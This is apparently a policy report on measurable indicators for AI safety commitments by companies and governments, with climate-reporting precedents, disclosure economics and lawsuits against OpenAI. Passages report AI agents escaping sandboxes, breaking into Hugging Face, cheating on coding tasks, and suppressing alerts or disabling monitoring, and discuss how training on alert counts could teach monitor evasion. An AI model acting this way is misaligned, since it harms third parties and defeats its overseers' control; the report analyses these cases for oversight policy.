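| Repairs | Percentage of auditors' serious findings fixed within 90 days | A follow-up check by the auditor | Companies may press auditors to call fewer findings serious |
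| Weakened commitments | Number of thresholds raised or safeguards dropped during the year | Old and new versions of the safety framework | Someone has to judge whether a new wording is weaker |

Only the safeguards test should become outdated quickly, which is why it gets new tasks each year. If the experts haven't succeeded after, say, 40 hours, the result should be recorded as "over 40 hours", not 40.

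The unit for unauthorised actions needs the most care. Suppose companies A and B each had two million agent runs in a year. A searched all its logs and found three incidents, while B searched a tenth of its logs and found one. B looks three times as good by a simple count, but it had five incidents per million runs searched, compared with 1.5 for A.

Even these rates are too uncertain to rank the two companies. Assuming that incidents occur independently and that B chose its logs at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 4.4 per million for A and 0.1 to 28 for B. B could narrow its interval by searching more of its logs, so companies should always report the number of runs searched alongside the indicator. They would also need to define a run the same way, because one company might count a week of an agent's work as a single run and another as a thousand.

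There is no overall score, because it would depend on how the indicators were weighted. There are no targets either, though a regulator or the companies could set some after a few years of results.

Much of this could start without a new law. New York's office has broad power to make rules and could probably ask companies to include the number of working days of outside testing in the reports they will already owe it. The six signatories of the Accord have promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and could agree on a common way to measure unauthorised actions as part of that work.

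## Indicators for commitments made by states

Governments have asked AI companies for tests, thresholds and reports, but have made very few measurable commitments on AI safety themselves. The joint texts they agreed at summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) contain no indicators for the governments' own actions, no baselines for measuring progress and no dates for reporting back.

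### What governments promised at the summits

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. They agreed to build policies that include "appropriate evaluation metrics", tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. They didn't specify the metrics and accepted that their approaches might differ, so a government that paid for one study of how to evaluate AI could claim to have kept this promise.

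The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit six months later, went a little further. In it, 27 countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. This could easily be turned into an indicator, such as the share of those models that outsiders had tested. But the countries only recognised this role and did not promise to perform it, so a score of 0% would not mean that a country had broken a commitment.

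The ministers also planned to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is the closest any of the texts comes to a deadline. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

A smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) mentions monitoring AI harms and safety incidents as a possible step and says the signatories intend to "report progress". It doesn't specify what they will report, when, or to whom.

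The New Delhi Declaration has by far the most supporters and the least to do with safety. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 supporters: 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the total as 91. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. Participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary initiatives, such as a platform for sharing tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, so it is hard to see how a country could fail to keep its commitment.

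It may be too early to expect more. Countries adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015 and its detailed reporting rules in 2018, and the first reports under those rules were not due until the end of 2024. On the same schedule, the states that met at Bletchley in 2023 would submit their first AI safety reports in 2032. AI is changing too fast to wait that long, which is a good reason to learn from treaties whose members have already had to choose between common and self-chosen indicators.

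### How the Paris Agreement tracks self-chosen pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Some countries promise to cut their total emissions, while others promise to cut emissions per unit of economic output or to plant forests. No single indicator of progress would fit all of these pledges. The transparency rules of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, are in a document called decision 18/CMA.1. They leave the choice of indicators to each country but regulate what it must do afterwards:

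1. The country names the indicators "that it has selected". They must be relevant to its pledge and can be numbers or descriptions.
2. It gives a baseline or other starting point for each indicator.
3. It reports the latest value for each year of the pledge and compares it with the starting point.
4. It supplies its definitions and methods, and explains how the methods are consistent with those it used when it made the pledge.
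5. Once the pledge period is over, it assesses whether it met its target.

States report most of this in tables with a common format. AI companies' safety frameworks would be much easier to track under similar rules. Anthropic, for example, could still have changed its capability thresholds in 2026, but it would have had to report against a fixed starting point and explain how each new version related to the original commitment.

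Teams of experts then review each report. They normally visit the country for its first report, with its consent. They are not allowed to judge whether the pledge or the indicators are adequate, and the rules require the whole review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers can ask how an indicator relates to the pledge, according to *Indicators for Tracking NDC Progress* (Leonardi, Romano and Vitullo, 2026). A country may therefore have to explain a poor indicator more clearly, but reviewers can't tell it to pick a better one.

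In addition to the indicators it chooses, each country must submit an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals, calculated using common international methods. This inventory is more useful for comparing countries than the indicators they choose.

Suppose three countries each emit 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases at the start. Country C's emissions all come from fossil-fuel power stations.

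| Country | Chosen indicator | Reported progress | What else changed | Emissions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Total emissions | Down 10% | Nothing relevant | 90 million tonnes |
| B | Emissions per unit of economic output | Down 30% | Economy grew by 60% | 112 million tonnes |
| C | Share of electricity from renewables | Up from 20% to 40% | Electricity use doubled | 150 million tonnes |

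B's final emissions are 100 × 0.7 × 1.6, or 112 million tonnes. C used to generate 80 of its 100 units of electricity from fossil fuels and now generates 120 of 200 that way, so its emissions have risen by half. A reports the smallest improvement but is the only country whose emissions fell. A reader who saw only the chosen indicators would probably rank the three countries in exactly the wrong order, a mistake anyone can correct with the inventories.

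### What the first climate reports showed

The first reports from 120 countries were due on 31 December 2024. Another 75, all least developed countries or small island states, could report when they chose. Leonardi and colleagues counted 117 reports by December 2025. Some of these almost certainly came from the group of 75, so the count doesn't show how many of the 120 complied. Only 92 countries submitted the tables for tracking their pledges.

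In those tables, the 92 countries described 137 indicators. Just over half (73) covered the whole economy, such as total emissions or emissions per unit of output. Another 30 covered energy, and 22 covered forests and other land use. A few covered transport, farming, industry or waste.

Leonardi and colleagues looked separately at the G20 because its members generally have more staff and experience and might have been expected to use similar indicators. They found that the indicators still varied considerably, partly because several members had combined different kinds of targets in one pledge, which made direct comparison difficult. Nineteen of the 20 members reported, but only 16 submitted the tracking tables and 11 the required projections.

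The official reviews rest on five principles: transparency, accuracy, consistency, completeness and comparability. *Experience from the first cycle of BTR reviews* (Srivastava, 2025), slides by an official of the UNFCCC secretariat, draws on eight published review reports and 32 reviews. In the parts on tracking pledges, the reviewers had identified significant issues only with transparency and completeness. The lack of significant comparability issues is very weak evidence that the indicators are comparable, because reviewers aren't allowed to question a country's choice of indicators, and each review report covers a single country, whereas comparability problems appear only when someone compares two countries' reports.

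Some pledges also depend on conditions, such as receiving foreign aid, and the country often doesn't describe those conditions. The UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) recommends that reviewers leave it to the country to assess whether its conditions were met. If the country says they weren't fully met, reviewers normally don't assess its progress towards that target.

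A state might promise to hold back its most dangerous AI models for as long as its rivals do the same. Letting each state decide for itself whether its rivals had met this condition would be dangerous, because it could then release a model whenever it liked without officially breaking its promise. A conditional promise between rivals needs an indicator for the condition as well as for the promise, and somebody other than the state that made the promise has to be able to check whether the condition has been met.

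Choosing their own indicators hasn't made reporting easy for countries either. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) records that more than 20 countries relied heavily on international consultants. One reason was difficulty tracking pledges, partly because of the "absence of standardized indicators". A few countries noted the need to consider the cost of collecting data before choosing an indicator. Companies that filled in the Hiroshima questionnaire faced a similar burden.

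However, more than 20 countries found that the new reporting system strengthened their climate governance, for example by improving coordination between institutions. Ema and colleagues heard something similar from companies in Tokyo.

Countries' second climate reports are due by December 2026, according to *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* by PATPA, a partnership of specialists in climate reporting. These reports will give outsiders a first chance to see which countries keep their indicators and which replace them. Countries may have good reasons to change indicators, but someone should check whether they tend to drop the ones on which they were doing badly.

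### Headline indicators for biodiversity

Countries made a different choice for biodiversity. In December 2022, they adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. Its monitoring rules give every country the same headline indicators and leave longer lists of more detailed indicators optional.

Under the best-known target of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, countries agreed to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030, in areas that are well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems. The headline indicator is the percentage of land and sea that is protected. A country could reach 30% by designating deserts and remote waters that nobody wanted to exploit, while leaving its richest forests open to logging. Its figure would be accurate and comparable with other countries' figures, but it would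 not show whether the protected areas met the target's other conditions. Optional indicators can cover those conditions, though countries that are doing badly on them have little reason to report them.

The biodiversity framework's common indicators capture only part of what matters. The Paris inventory has this weakness to a lesser degree, because it records greenhouse gas emissions, which are what countries are trying to reduce. Neither biodiversity nor AI safety can be reduced to a single quantity, so an AI scheme is likely to have the same problem as the biodiversity framework, even if it copies the format of the Paris reports.

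### How far the comparison with AI holds

In all three fields, states make different promises and guard their sovereignty, and no world authority can punish them for falling short. The Paris rules show that many governments will still accept common reporting tables, starting points and visits from foreign experts, provided nobody grades their ambition. States could adopt a similar format for AI quickly, because it doesn't require them to agree on what a safe model is.

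The most important difference is that emissions have an agreed unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, and scientists can express other greenhouse gases as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. AI risk has no such unit. Nobody can add a break-in by an AI agent to a chatbot's advice on nerve agents and get a meaningful total. Governments do have a unit for the computing used to train a model, but it measures an input rather than risk. A model that took twice as many operations to train isn't twice as dangerous, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

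Outsiders can also estimate emissions without a government's help. A government that understated its coal use would have to hide mines, trains and power stations, and its figures would have to fit with its trading partners' records. A dangerous AI model, however, is a file that a state could have without any visible sign.

Frontier AI is also much more concentrated than emissions. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are all based in the United States, China or France. If those companies are a fair guide to the frontier, at least 84 of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no frontier developer to report on.

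A few governments could cover most of frontier AI development, which makes agreement easier in one way. But the scheme would lose most of its value if either the United States or China stayed out. The precedents aren't encouraging, because the United States has left the Paris Agreement and never joined the biodiversity convention.

Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI than for emissions. A rival gains little from another country's emissions inventory, but it could learn a lot from the details of how a model fails a test on biological weapons. The Paris rules require reviewers to protect any information a country designates as confidential. That may be enough for commercial data about a steelworks, but it's hard to imagine the United States trusting a Chinese reviewer with such test results under the same rule, or China trusting an American one.

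Finally, the climate process is slow. Countries report every two years, and a review takes up to 12 months. Anthropic revised its safety framework repeatedly in 2026, so a review on that timetable could cover rules and models that a company had already replaced.

### Four indicators that states could report

States could start with four indicators based on topics they have already discussed at the summits. These would complement the illustrative common core for companies by measuring what governments do. The table separates what another state could check without help from what it would have to take on trust.

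| Indicator | What another state can check alone | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity: full-time government staff who test frontier models | Published budgets, job adverts and test results | The testers' skill and their access to unreleased models |
| Share of domestic frontier models that the government or an independent body tested before release | Which models are public, and any published results | Models kept secret; how hard the testers tried |
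| Legal duty on developers to report serious incidents | The wording of the law | Whether companies obey it and officials enforce it |
| Time taken to notify other affected states of a serious incident | When the message arrived | When the sender learned of the incident; incidents it never mentioned |

The legal duty and the notification time make sense for every state, since a company or public body in any country might use an AI agent that causes harm abroad. Testing capacity is useful mainly to states that have a frontier developer or want to check foreign models before relying on them. The share of domestic models tested applies only to the few states with a frontier developer. Other states should answer "not applicable" rather than claim 100%, to avoid the problem of Palantir's default points.

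#### Testing capacity

Staff numbers are a weak measure of what an AI safety institute can do. A government with 200 testers and no access to unreleased models may learn less than one with 20 testers who can examine each model for a month before release. States could measure skill more directly with a joint exercise, which would build on the plan by ministers in Seoul to share evaluation datasets between their safety institutes.

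The organisers would plant dangerous behaviours in a small model and give the same model to each institute, which would report how many it found. The model would be built for the exercise and contain no company's secrets, so even rivals could take part.

The exercise would need many planted behaviours. If there were only ten, and two equally good institutes each had a 65% chance of finding any one of them, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. With 40, the same percentage gap (12 or more) would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

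Even a good score would show only that an institute can find such behaviours in a small model, not that the government lets the institute examine the country's most powerful models or that anyone acts on the results.

#### Share of domestic frontier models tested

To calculate this share, states need to agree on which models are domestic and which are at the frontier. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in another country, both countries might count it, or neither might. Counting each model in the country where its developer is headquartered would be simple, but the country hosting the data centre would have nothing to report. To define the frontier, states could use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from the American state laws.

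The total number of models is the hardest part to verify. Suppose a state truthfully reports that it tested all eight frontier models its companies released this year. If the companies also had four models that they used only internally and that nobody outside tested, the share for all frontier models would be 8 out of 12, or 67%, but a rival state would see only the reported 100%.

Watching data centres from outside would be of limited help, because a satellite could show that a building exists and roughly how much power it might use, but not what its chips were being used for. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The data centre could therefore train a frontier model in a month and spend the other eleven months of the year answering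 customers' questions.

Stronger checks would require cooperation from the state under inspection. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level of assurance for this, but didn't expect it to be feasible before late 2027. Until then, states should call this indicator "the share of publicly released models tested", because others can check that part. They could report internal models separately, with a clear warning that nobody has confirmed the number.

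#### Duty to report incidents

Whether a country legally requires frontier developers to report incidents is the easiest of the four indicators to check, because laws are public, but a yes or no alone would be misleading. In the United States, the duty comes from the laws of three states rather than a federal AI law, so a single answer for the country would be hard to interpret. The definition of an incident matters even more, since a country could answer "yes" with a law that might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The indicator should therefore include the deadline, the definition and the share of the country's frontier developers that the law covers.

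It is harder to tell whether a duty to report incidents works in practice. If a government receives no reports, its companies might be very careful or very secretive. Other states can get some idea by comparing the incidents reported to the government with those that victims, journalists and foreign agencies discovered on their own.

Suppose the government's list has 20 incidents, the outsiders' list has 12, and three incidents are on both. The government therefore knew about only 3 of the 12 incidents that outsiders found, or 25%. If it knew about 25% of all incidents, the 20 on its list imply a total of about 80. In general, the estimate is

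total incidents ≈ (government's list × outsiders' list) / incidents on both lists.

This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to appear on the second. That is doubtful here, because a dramatic incident is more likely both to reach the press and to be reported by the company. This would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so the true total could be well above 80. The estimate is also very rough because it is based on only three shared incidents.

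Still, the method has an advantage for states that don't trust each other, because the government wouldn't have to publish its list. A trusted third party could compare the two lists and announce only the three numbers.

#### Time to notify other states

The receiving state can easily verify the end of the interval, because it knows when the warning arrived, but the start is harder to verify. Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that its agents have broken into a foreign hospital's computers. It tells its own government at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later, which is the deadline in New York's law. The government warns the hospital's country at 9 a.m. on Friday. The government can report a notification time of 24 hours, although the warning arrived 96 hours after the company discovered the break-in.

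The clock should start when the developer discovers the incident, because what matters to the other state is how long it was exposed without knowing. This would give governments a reason to set short deadlines for their own companies. Under California's 15-day limit, a government that acts within a day of hearing about an incident could still take 16 days from its discovery. Investigators could check the starting time against the company's logs, if they were allowed to see them.

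An average notification time also leaves out any incidents the state concealed. If a state reported one incident after one hour and concealed nine others, its average would be one hour. States should therefore publish the number of notifications alongside the average time, and recipients should pool their records of incidents they had to discover themselves.

A regular drill could test part of the warning system. One state would send a practice warning at an unannounced time, and the other would record how long its officials took to respond. This would reveal a wrong telephone number or an unstaffed office before a real emergency, but it wouldn't show whether a government would admit that one of its companies had caused the damage.

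## Incentives to report, to stay silent and to game the measure

A company deciding whether to publish a safety figure has to consider what people will think if it doesn't. In theory, this alone should make nearly every company publish. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this argument about sellers in general, and Paul Milgrom independently reached the same conclusion that year.

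In a hypothetical market, three firms sell products of quality 9, 5 and 1. Buyers know these three values but not which firm has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect.

1. If all three firms stay silent, buyers expect the average, 5, from each. The best firm would rather get credit for 9, so it discloses.
2. The two firms that are still silent have an average quality of 3. The middle firm is worth 5, so it discloses too.
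3. Only the worst firm is left, and its silence reveals that its quality is 1. It gains nothing by hiding.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, a company that published nothing about its tests would in effect be admitting that its tests were the worst, and nobody would need to make reporting compulsory.

The argument also gives buyers a reason to distrust partial disclosure. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a low lifetime cost, counting the purchase and the fuel. A sceptical buyer would ask about repairs, which the chart leaves out.

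### Why silence survives in AI safety

Unravelling requires that outsiders can check the claims, that disclosure costs firms little, that the audience knows what a silent firm is withholding, and that quality has only one dimension. The economists Hotz and Xiao list verifiable claims and negligible disclosure costs as conditions of the original result, and observe that new technology keeps adding ways for products to differ. In AI safety, each of the four conditions fails at least some of the time.

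If nobody can check the claims, a firm with a quality of 1 can claim a 9. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that antifraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but few people can check how well it protects its model weights.

Disclosure can also hurt a firm. If the harm to each firm is equivalent to losing three points of quality, the best firm still discloses, because 9 − 3 = 6 is better than the 5 it gets when everyone is silent. The middle firm doesn't, because 5 − 3 = 2 is worse than the 3 it gets by staying silent. Disclosure stops there, so buyers can't tell the middle firm from the worst one. For a large AI company, the fee for an audit is trivial, but publishing details could help an attacker or somebody who wants to sue. Wang and colleagues also note that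 a company may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with governments or other companies.

An audience that has never thought of a danger won't be suspicious when a company doesn't mention it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a single seller whose product may have a harmful effect that some consumers don't know is possible. The more of these consumers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose. The same thing can happen with the three firms. If 60% of buyers assume any silent firm deserves a 9, and the other 40% correctly expect an average of 3 from the two silent firms, the middle firm gets an average of 6.6 by saying nothing and 5 by telling the truth. Before the summer of 2026, few customers are likely to have asked an AI company whether its agents could escape from a test.

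Li and colleagues also found that a seller discloses more if it can target the information well enough to keep it from unaware consumers. AI companies can do this by sending documents privately to clients who ask for them, which informs those clients but not the public. The OECD found that many business suppliers share documents this way.

Quality in AI safety has many dimensions, so there may be no best firm to start the process. One company may have strong safeguards against misuse but poor security for its weights, while another has the reverse. Customers with different priorities will disagree about which is better.

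The theory also assumes that buyers will pay more for higher quality. That assumption is weak for AI safety because many potential victims aren't customers. For example, Hugging Face was the target of OpenAI's agents in July, not the buyer of a faulty product. A customer who wants good code at a low price has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers' computers.

Capabilities fit the theory much better because buyers can test them and pay for better models, and publishing a benchmark score costs little. As unravelling would predict, the White House signatories all reported their models' capabilities, but most reported no safety evaluations for severe risks.

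Other industries have resisted disclosure too. In 2000, an American hospital association opposed a Clinton administration proposal to make hospitals report all fatal and other serious medical errors. An association speaks for its members as a group, so its opposition doesn't show whether the best hospitals expected to benefit from comparison and welcomed the proposal.

### Who reports and what silence means

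According to Bogen and colleagues, 17 organisations took part in the task force that helped to develop the Hiroshima reporting framework, but fewer than half of them, so at most eight, had submitted a report by late November 2025. Lack of awareness or understanding can't explain why the rest hadn't reported, but the figure doesn't show whether they had something to hide, had too little time or saw no benefit.

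Participation was higher in the HAIP Partners Community, a group of 27 companies and international organisations that supports the framework. Most of the developers and deployers in the group reported, but they had already volunteered to promote the framework, so this is weak evidence of how other companies would behave.

An organisation's size also seems to affect whether it reports. Eighteen of the first 24 organisations to report had at least 250 employees. Some of the smaller ones used their reports as advertising and cited many standards to appear more mature than their size would suggest. A little-known firm can gain more from this publicity than a famous developer can. The order in which organisations report may therefore depend on who needs attention, whereas in Grossman's argument it depends on quality.

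A company's failure to report also goes largely unnoticed. Bogen and colleagues surveyed people recruited from the AI community, and about half of the respondents were familiar with the framework but didn't know it in detail. The general public presumably knows even less, and customers can't penalise a company for being absent from a list they have never seen.

How much readers should infer from silence depends on how often good and bad companies report. Imagine that half of all companies have good practices and half have poor ones, and compare two kinds of information:

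| Information | Good companies that publish it | Poor companies that publish it | Chance that a silent company is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of safety tests | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | 20% | 10% | 53% |

In an invented example of 100 companies, 10 good ones and 30 poor ones say nothing about their tests, so 30 of the 40 silent companies are poor. Nearly all companies stay silent about how they guard their model weights, so a reader learns almost nothing from that silence. A missing test summary is therefore a much stronger reason for suspicion than a missing description of weight security. The same reasoning applies to companies that skip a survey, as four did for the AI Safety Index.

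### How a good measure goes bad

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A measure is useful because it tends to rise and fall with something people care about. When a reward depends on the measure, people have a reason to raise it in ways that don't improve what they care about.

The number of days that outsiders spend testing a model is a reasonable sign of care as long as companies aren't rewarded for raising it. Suppose a company spends $200,000 on 20 days of work by specialists, who have a 5% chance each day of finding a certain serious fault and a 64% chance overall. A government then announces that it will prefer suppliers whose models have had at least 100 days of outside testing. The company now spends the same $200,000 on 100 days of work by cheaper testers, who have a 0.5%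 chance each day and a 39% chance overall. It reports five times as many days of testing but is less likely to find the fault, and a rival that kept its specialists would look careless by comparison.

Selection, where a company publishes only its best figures, misrepresents the company's conduct without changing it. The problem described by Goodhart's law is worse in this respect, because rewarding good figures can lead the company to do less useful work than before.

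In most fields, only the people or organisations being measured can game a measure, but in AI the model can too. GPT-5.6 Sol did so when it cheated on METR's coding tasks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. If a company judged its agents by the number of alerts, they would appear to improve whenever they suppressed alerts or disabled monitoring. If it also trained its models to set off fewer alerts, it might teach them to evade the monitor.

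Staging some violations and counting how many the monitor catches would help to show whether a fall in alerts reflects fewer violations or poorer detection. For instance, alerts about real violations might fall from 50 a month to 10, while the share of staged violations that the monitor catches falls from 90% to 20%. The estimated number of real violations would then have fallen only slightly, from 50 / 0.9 ≈ 56 a month to 10 / 0.2 = 50. This estimate assumes that staged violations are as hard to catch as real ones, which may not hold if a model can recognise a test.

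Using several measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one may worsen another. The company in the testing example would find it harder to hide its switch to cheap testers if it also had to publish how many serious faults they found. But if a reward depended on that number, the company could game it too, by asking the testers to classify trivial faults as serious.

### The cost of reporting alone

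A company that reports ten incidents when its rivals report none will look dangerous, even if it has only been more thorough. If all of them reported, readers could see that incidents were common, and each company would lose much less. Every company may therefore prefer that all of them report rather than none, yet be unwilling to go first. Wang and colleagues warn that voluntary measures are less likely to succeed when they require coordinated action like this. Publishing on the same day would help, provided no company could back out after seeing its own figures.

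Comparability makes the problem worse. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may be reluctant to support comparability if it would expose gaps between their practices and their peers'. Even a company with average practices can't be sure where it would rank.

Outside pressure can work the other way. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in the week that California sued it, and ITPro writes that political pressure forced the company to act. The lawsuit can't have been the main cause, since OpenAI had promised outside evaluators in September and four agreements take time to negotiate. The summer's incidents and the Accord are much more likely causes. They made a promise of outside assessment valuable to OpenAI but did less to ensure that the assessment would be demanding.

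### California's suit against OpenAI

A company's public statements about safety can also end up in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its development and testing of dangerous models are a public nuisance, meaning that they affect a considerable number of people.

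The suit relies partly on OpenAI's public statements about safety. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to stop models from breaking out. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI also failed to follow its own internal policies. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite having assured the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight.

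Other parts of the suit don't depend on what OpenAI said about safety. Bonta's filing, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), lists "deficient safety procedures" and testing without oversight alongside the misleading statements. The nuisance claim mainly concerns what OpenAI did. A company therefore couldn't have avoided this lawsuit just by making no promises, though the state would have had fewer grounds for it.

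OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models and that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The size of the risk is very uncertain. According to International Business Times UK, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and has named two defendants so far, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. The state also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI works.

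### Whether vague promises are safer

Compare two statements a company might make about its tests:

- "We test our models in secure environments."
- "None of our test environments has a connection to the internet, and an outside team confirms this every month."

The second statement is a much better basis for an indicator, but a single forgotten connection would prove it false. The first is hard to disprove because the company can argue about what "secure" means. American courts also often treat very general boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the first statement, and rules that punish only false statements give the company a reason to follow that advice.

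But the assurances that Bonta attacks in his introduction are fairly general ones, such as "robust monitoring". If the court finds them misleading, vague promises will become riskier and lose some of their advantage over precise ones. If it decides they were too general to deceive anyone, companies will learn that precise promises carry more legal risk.

Careful record-keeping creates a similar risk. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta then used the figure in his public statement. A company that had never looked for such cases couldn't have supplied it. Four non-profit groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have used the industry's own investigations similarly. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*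 (2026), cites reports that several companies were investigating first dozens and eventually thousands of incidents.

Writing down internal warnings can also be risky. According to Fortune (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers. Such cases should deter companies from ignoring warnings, but they could also deter employees from putting warnings in emails, which would leave auditors with less to examine.

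Staying silent can be risky, however. A company can ignore a think tank's survey with few consequences, but an attorney general can issue subpoenas. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. His office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Officials may assume the worst when a company withholds information, much as buyers do in Grossman's argument. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

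### Five ways to change the incentives

A company that knows of a serious fault can report it truthfully, publish a false report or say nothing. Its choice depends on what each option costs. For example, a truthful report might cost it $10 million in lost sales and legal trouble. A false report might carry a 5% risk of a $100 million penalty, or $5 million on average. Silence might cost $3 million because a few customers become suspicious.

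| Policy | Truthful report | False report | Silence | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10m | $5m | $3m | Silence |
| Publish the names of non-reporters, which adds $9m to the cost of silence | $10m | $5m | $12m | False report |
| Prefer any company that reports when awarding contracts, worth $8m | $2m | Gain of $3m | $3m | False report |
| Legal protection for honest reports, worth $6m | $4m | $5m | $3m | Silence |
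| Better checks, which catch 20% of false reports | $10m | $20m | $3m | Silence |
| Better checks and publishing names | $10m | $20m | $12m | Truthful report |

The figures in this example are invented, and different ones would give different results. Rewarding reports without checking them can make lying a company's best choice, and punishing lies without rewarding reports can leave companies silent. With these figures, telling the truth is the best choice only when a policy both rewards reporting and punishes lying.

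#### Preference in procurement

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. This would address the lack of buyers who pay for safety. If filing a report were enough to qualify, a company could submit just a page of links. To reward accuracy, the buyer would have to require an external assessor to confirm the main claims. The buyer should also avoid rewarding a high score on a single indicator, because of Goodhart's law. It could reward complete and confirmed answers, and set a separate safety requirement for contracts that need one.

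#### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. For example, a state could agree not to use an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it within 72 hours. Companies would then risk less by investigating carefully and admitting what they find. But if the rule protects any report, a company could file a misleading one to gain immunity. It would be better to withdraw the protection when a report is false or leaves out something important, and to protect only the report, so that victims could still sue over the incident using other evidence.

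#### Insurance

An insurer that pays for the damage an AI agent causes has a good financial reason to reward accurate reporting. It can offer lower premiums for good controls, send its own inspectors and refuse to pay if the company lied on its application. Of the five remedies, insurance is the most directly linked to accuracy. But the insurer doesn't have to publish what it learns, so the public may be no better informed.

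The risk is also hard to price. If good controls halve the chance of a $500 million claim from 1% to 0.5% a year, they should be worth a discount of about $2.5 million a year. But an insurer could learn little about a company's controls from its claims record, because a company with poor controls has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim, compared with 95% for a company with good ones. The insurer would therefore have to assess the controls directly and would face the same difficulties as any other assessor. A catastrophic incident could also cost more than any insurer could pay.

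#### Publishing the names of non-reporters

A public list of companies that haven't reported takes little effort to keep and makes their silence visible. METR's record of who has published a safety framework already does this for the Seoul commitments. But a company can get off such a list with a single vague paragraph. Listing the questions each company hasn't answered would be harder to evade. Companies should be allowed to state a security reason for not answering, because otherwise the list would push them to publish information that helps attackers.

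#### Penalties for false statements

Penalties encourage companies that report to be accurate, as long as someone can detect a lie. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so a $1 million fine with a 10% chance of detection costs $100,000 on average, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. Better checks may do more than a larger fine, because auditors can also find honest mistakes.

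Penalties for false reports don't by themselves make a silent company report, and they may lead a nervous one to stop. The American state laws on frontier AI avoid part of this problem by making reports compulsory and including a good-faith exception. The organisers of a voluntary scheme could let companies correct a report within, say, 60 days of discovering a mistake, so that a company that had honestly missed an incident could add it without being accused of lying.

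## What present monitoring misses

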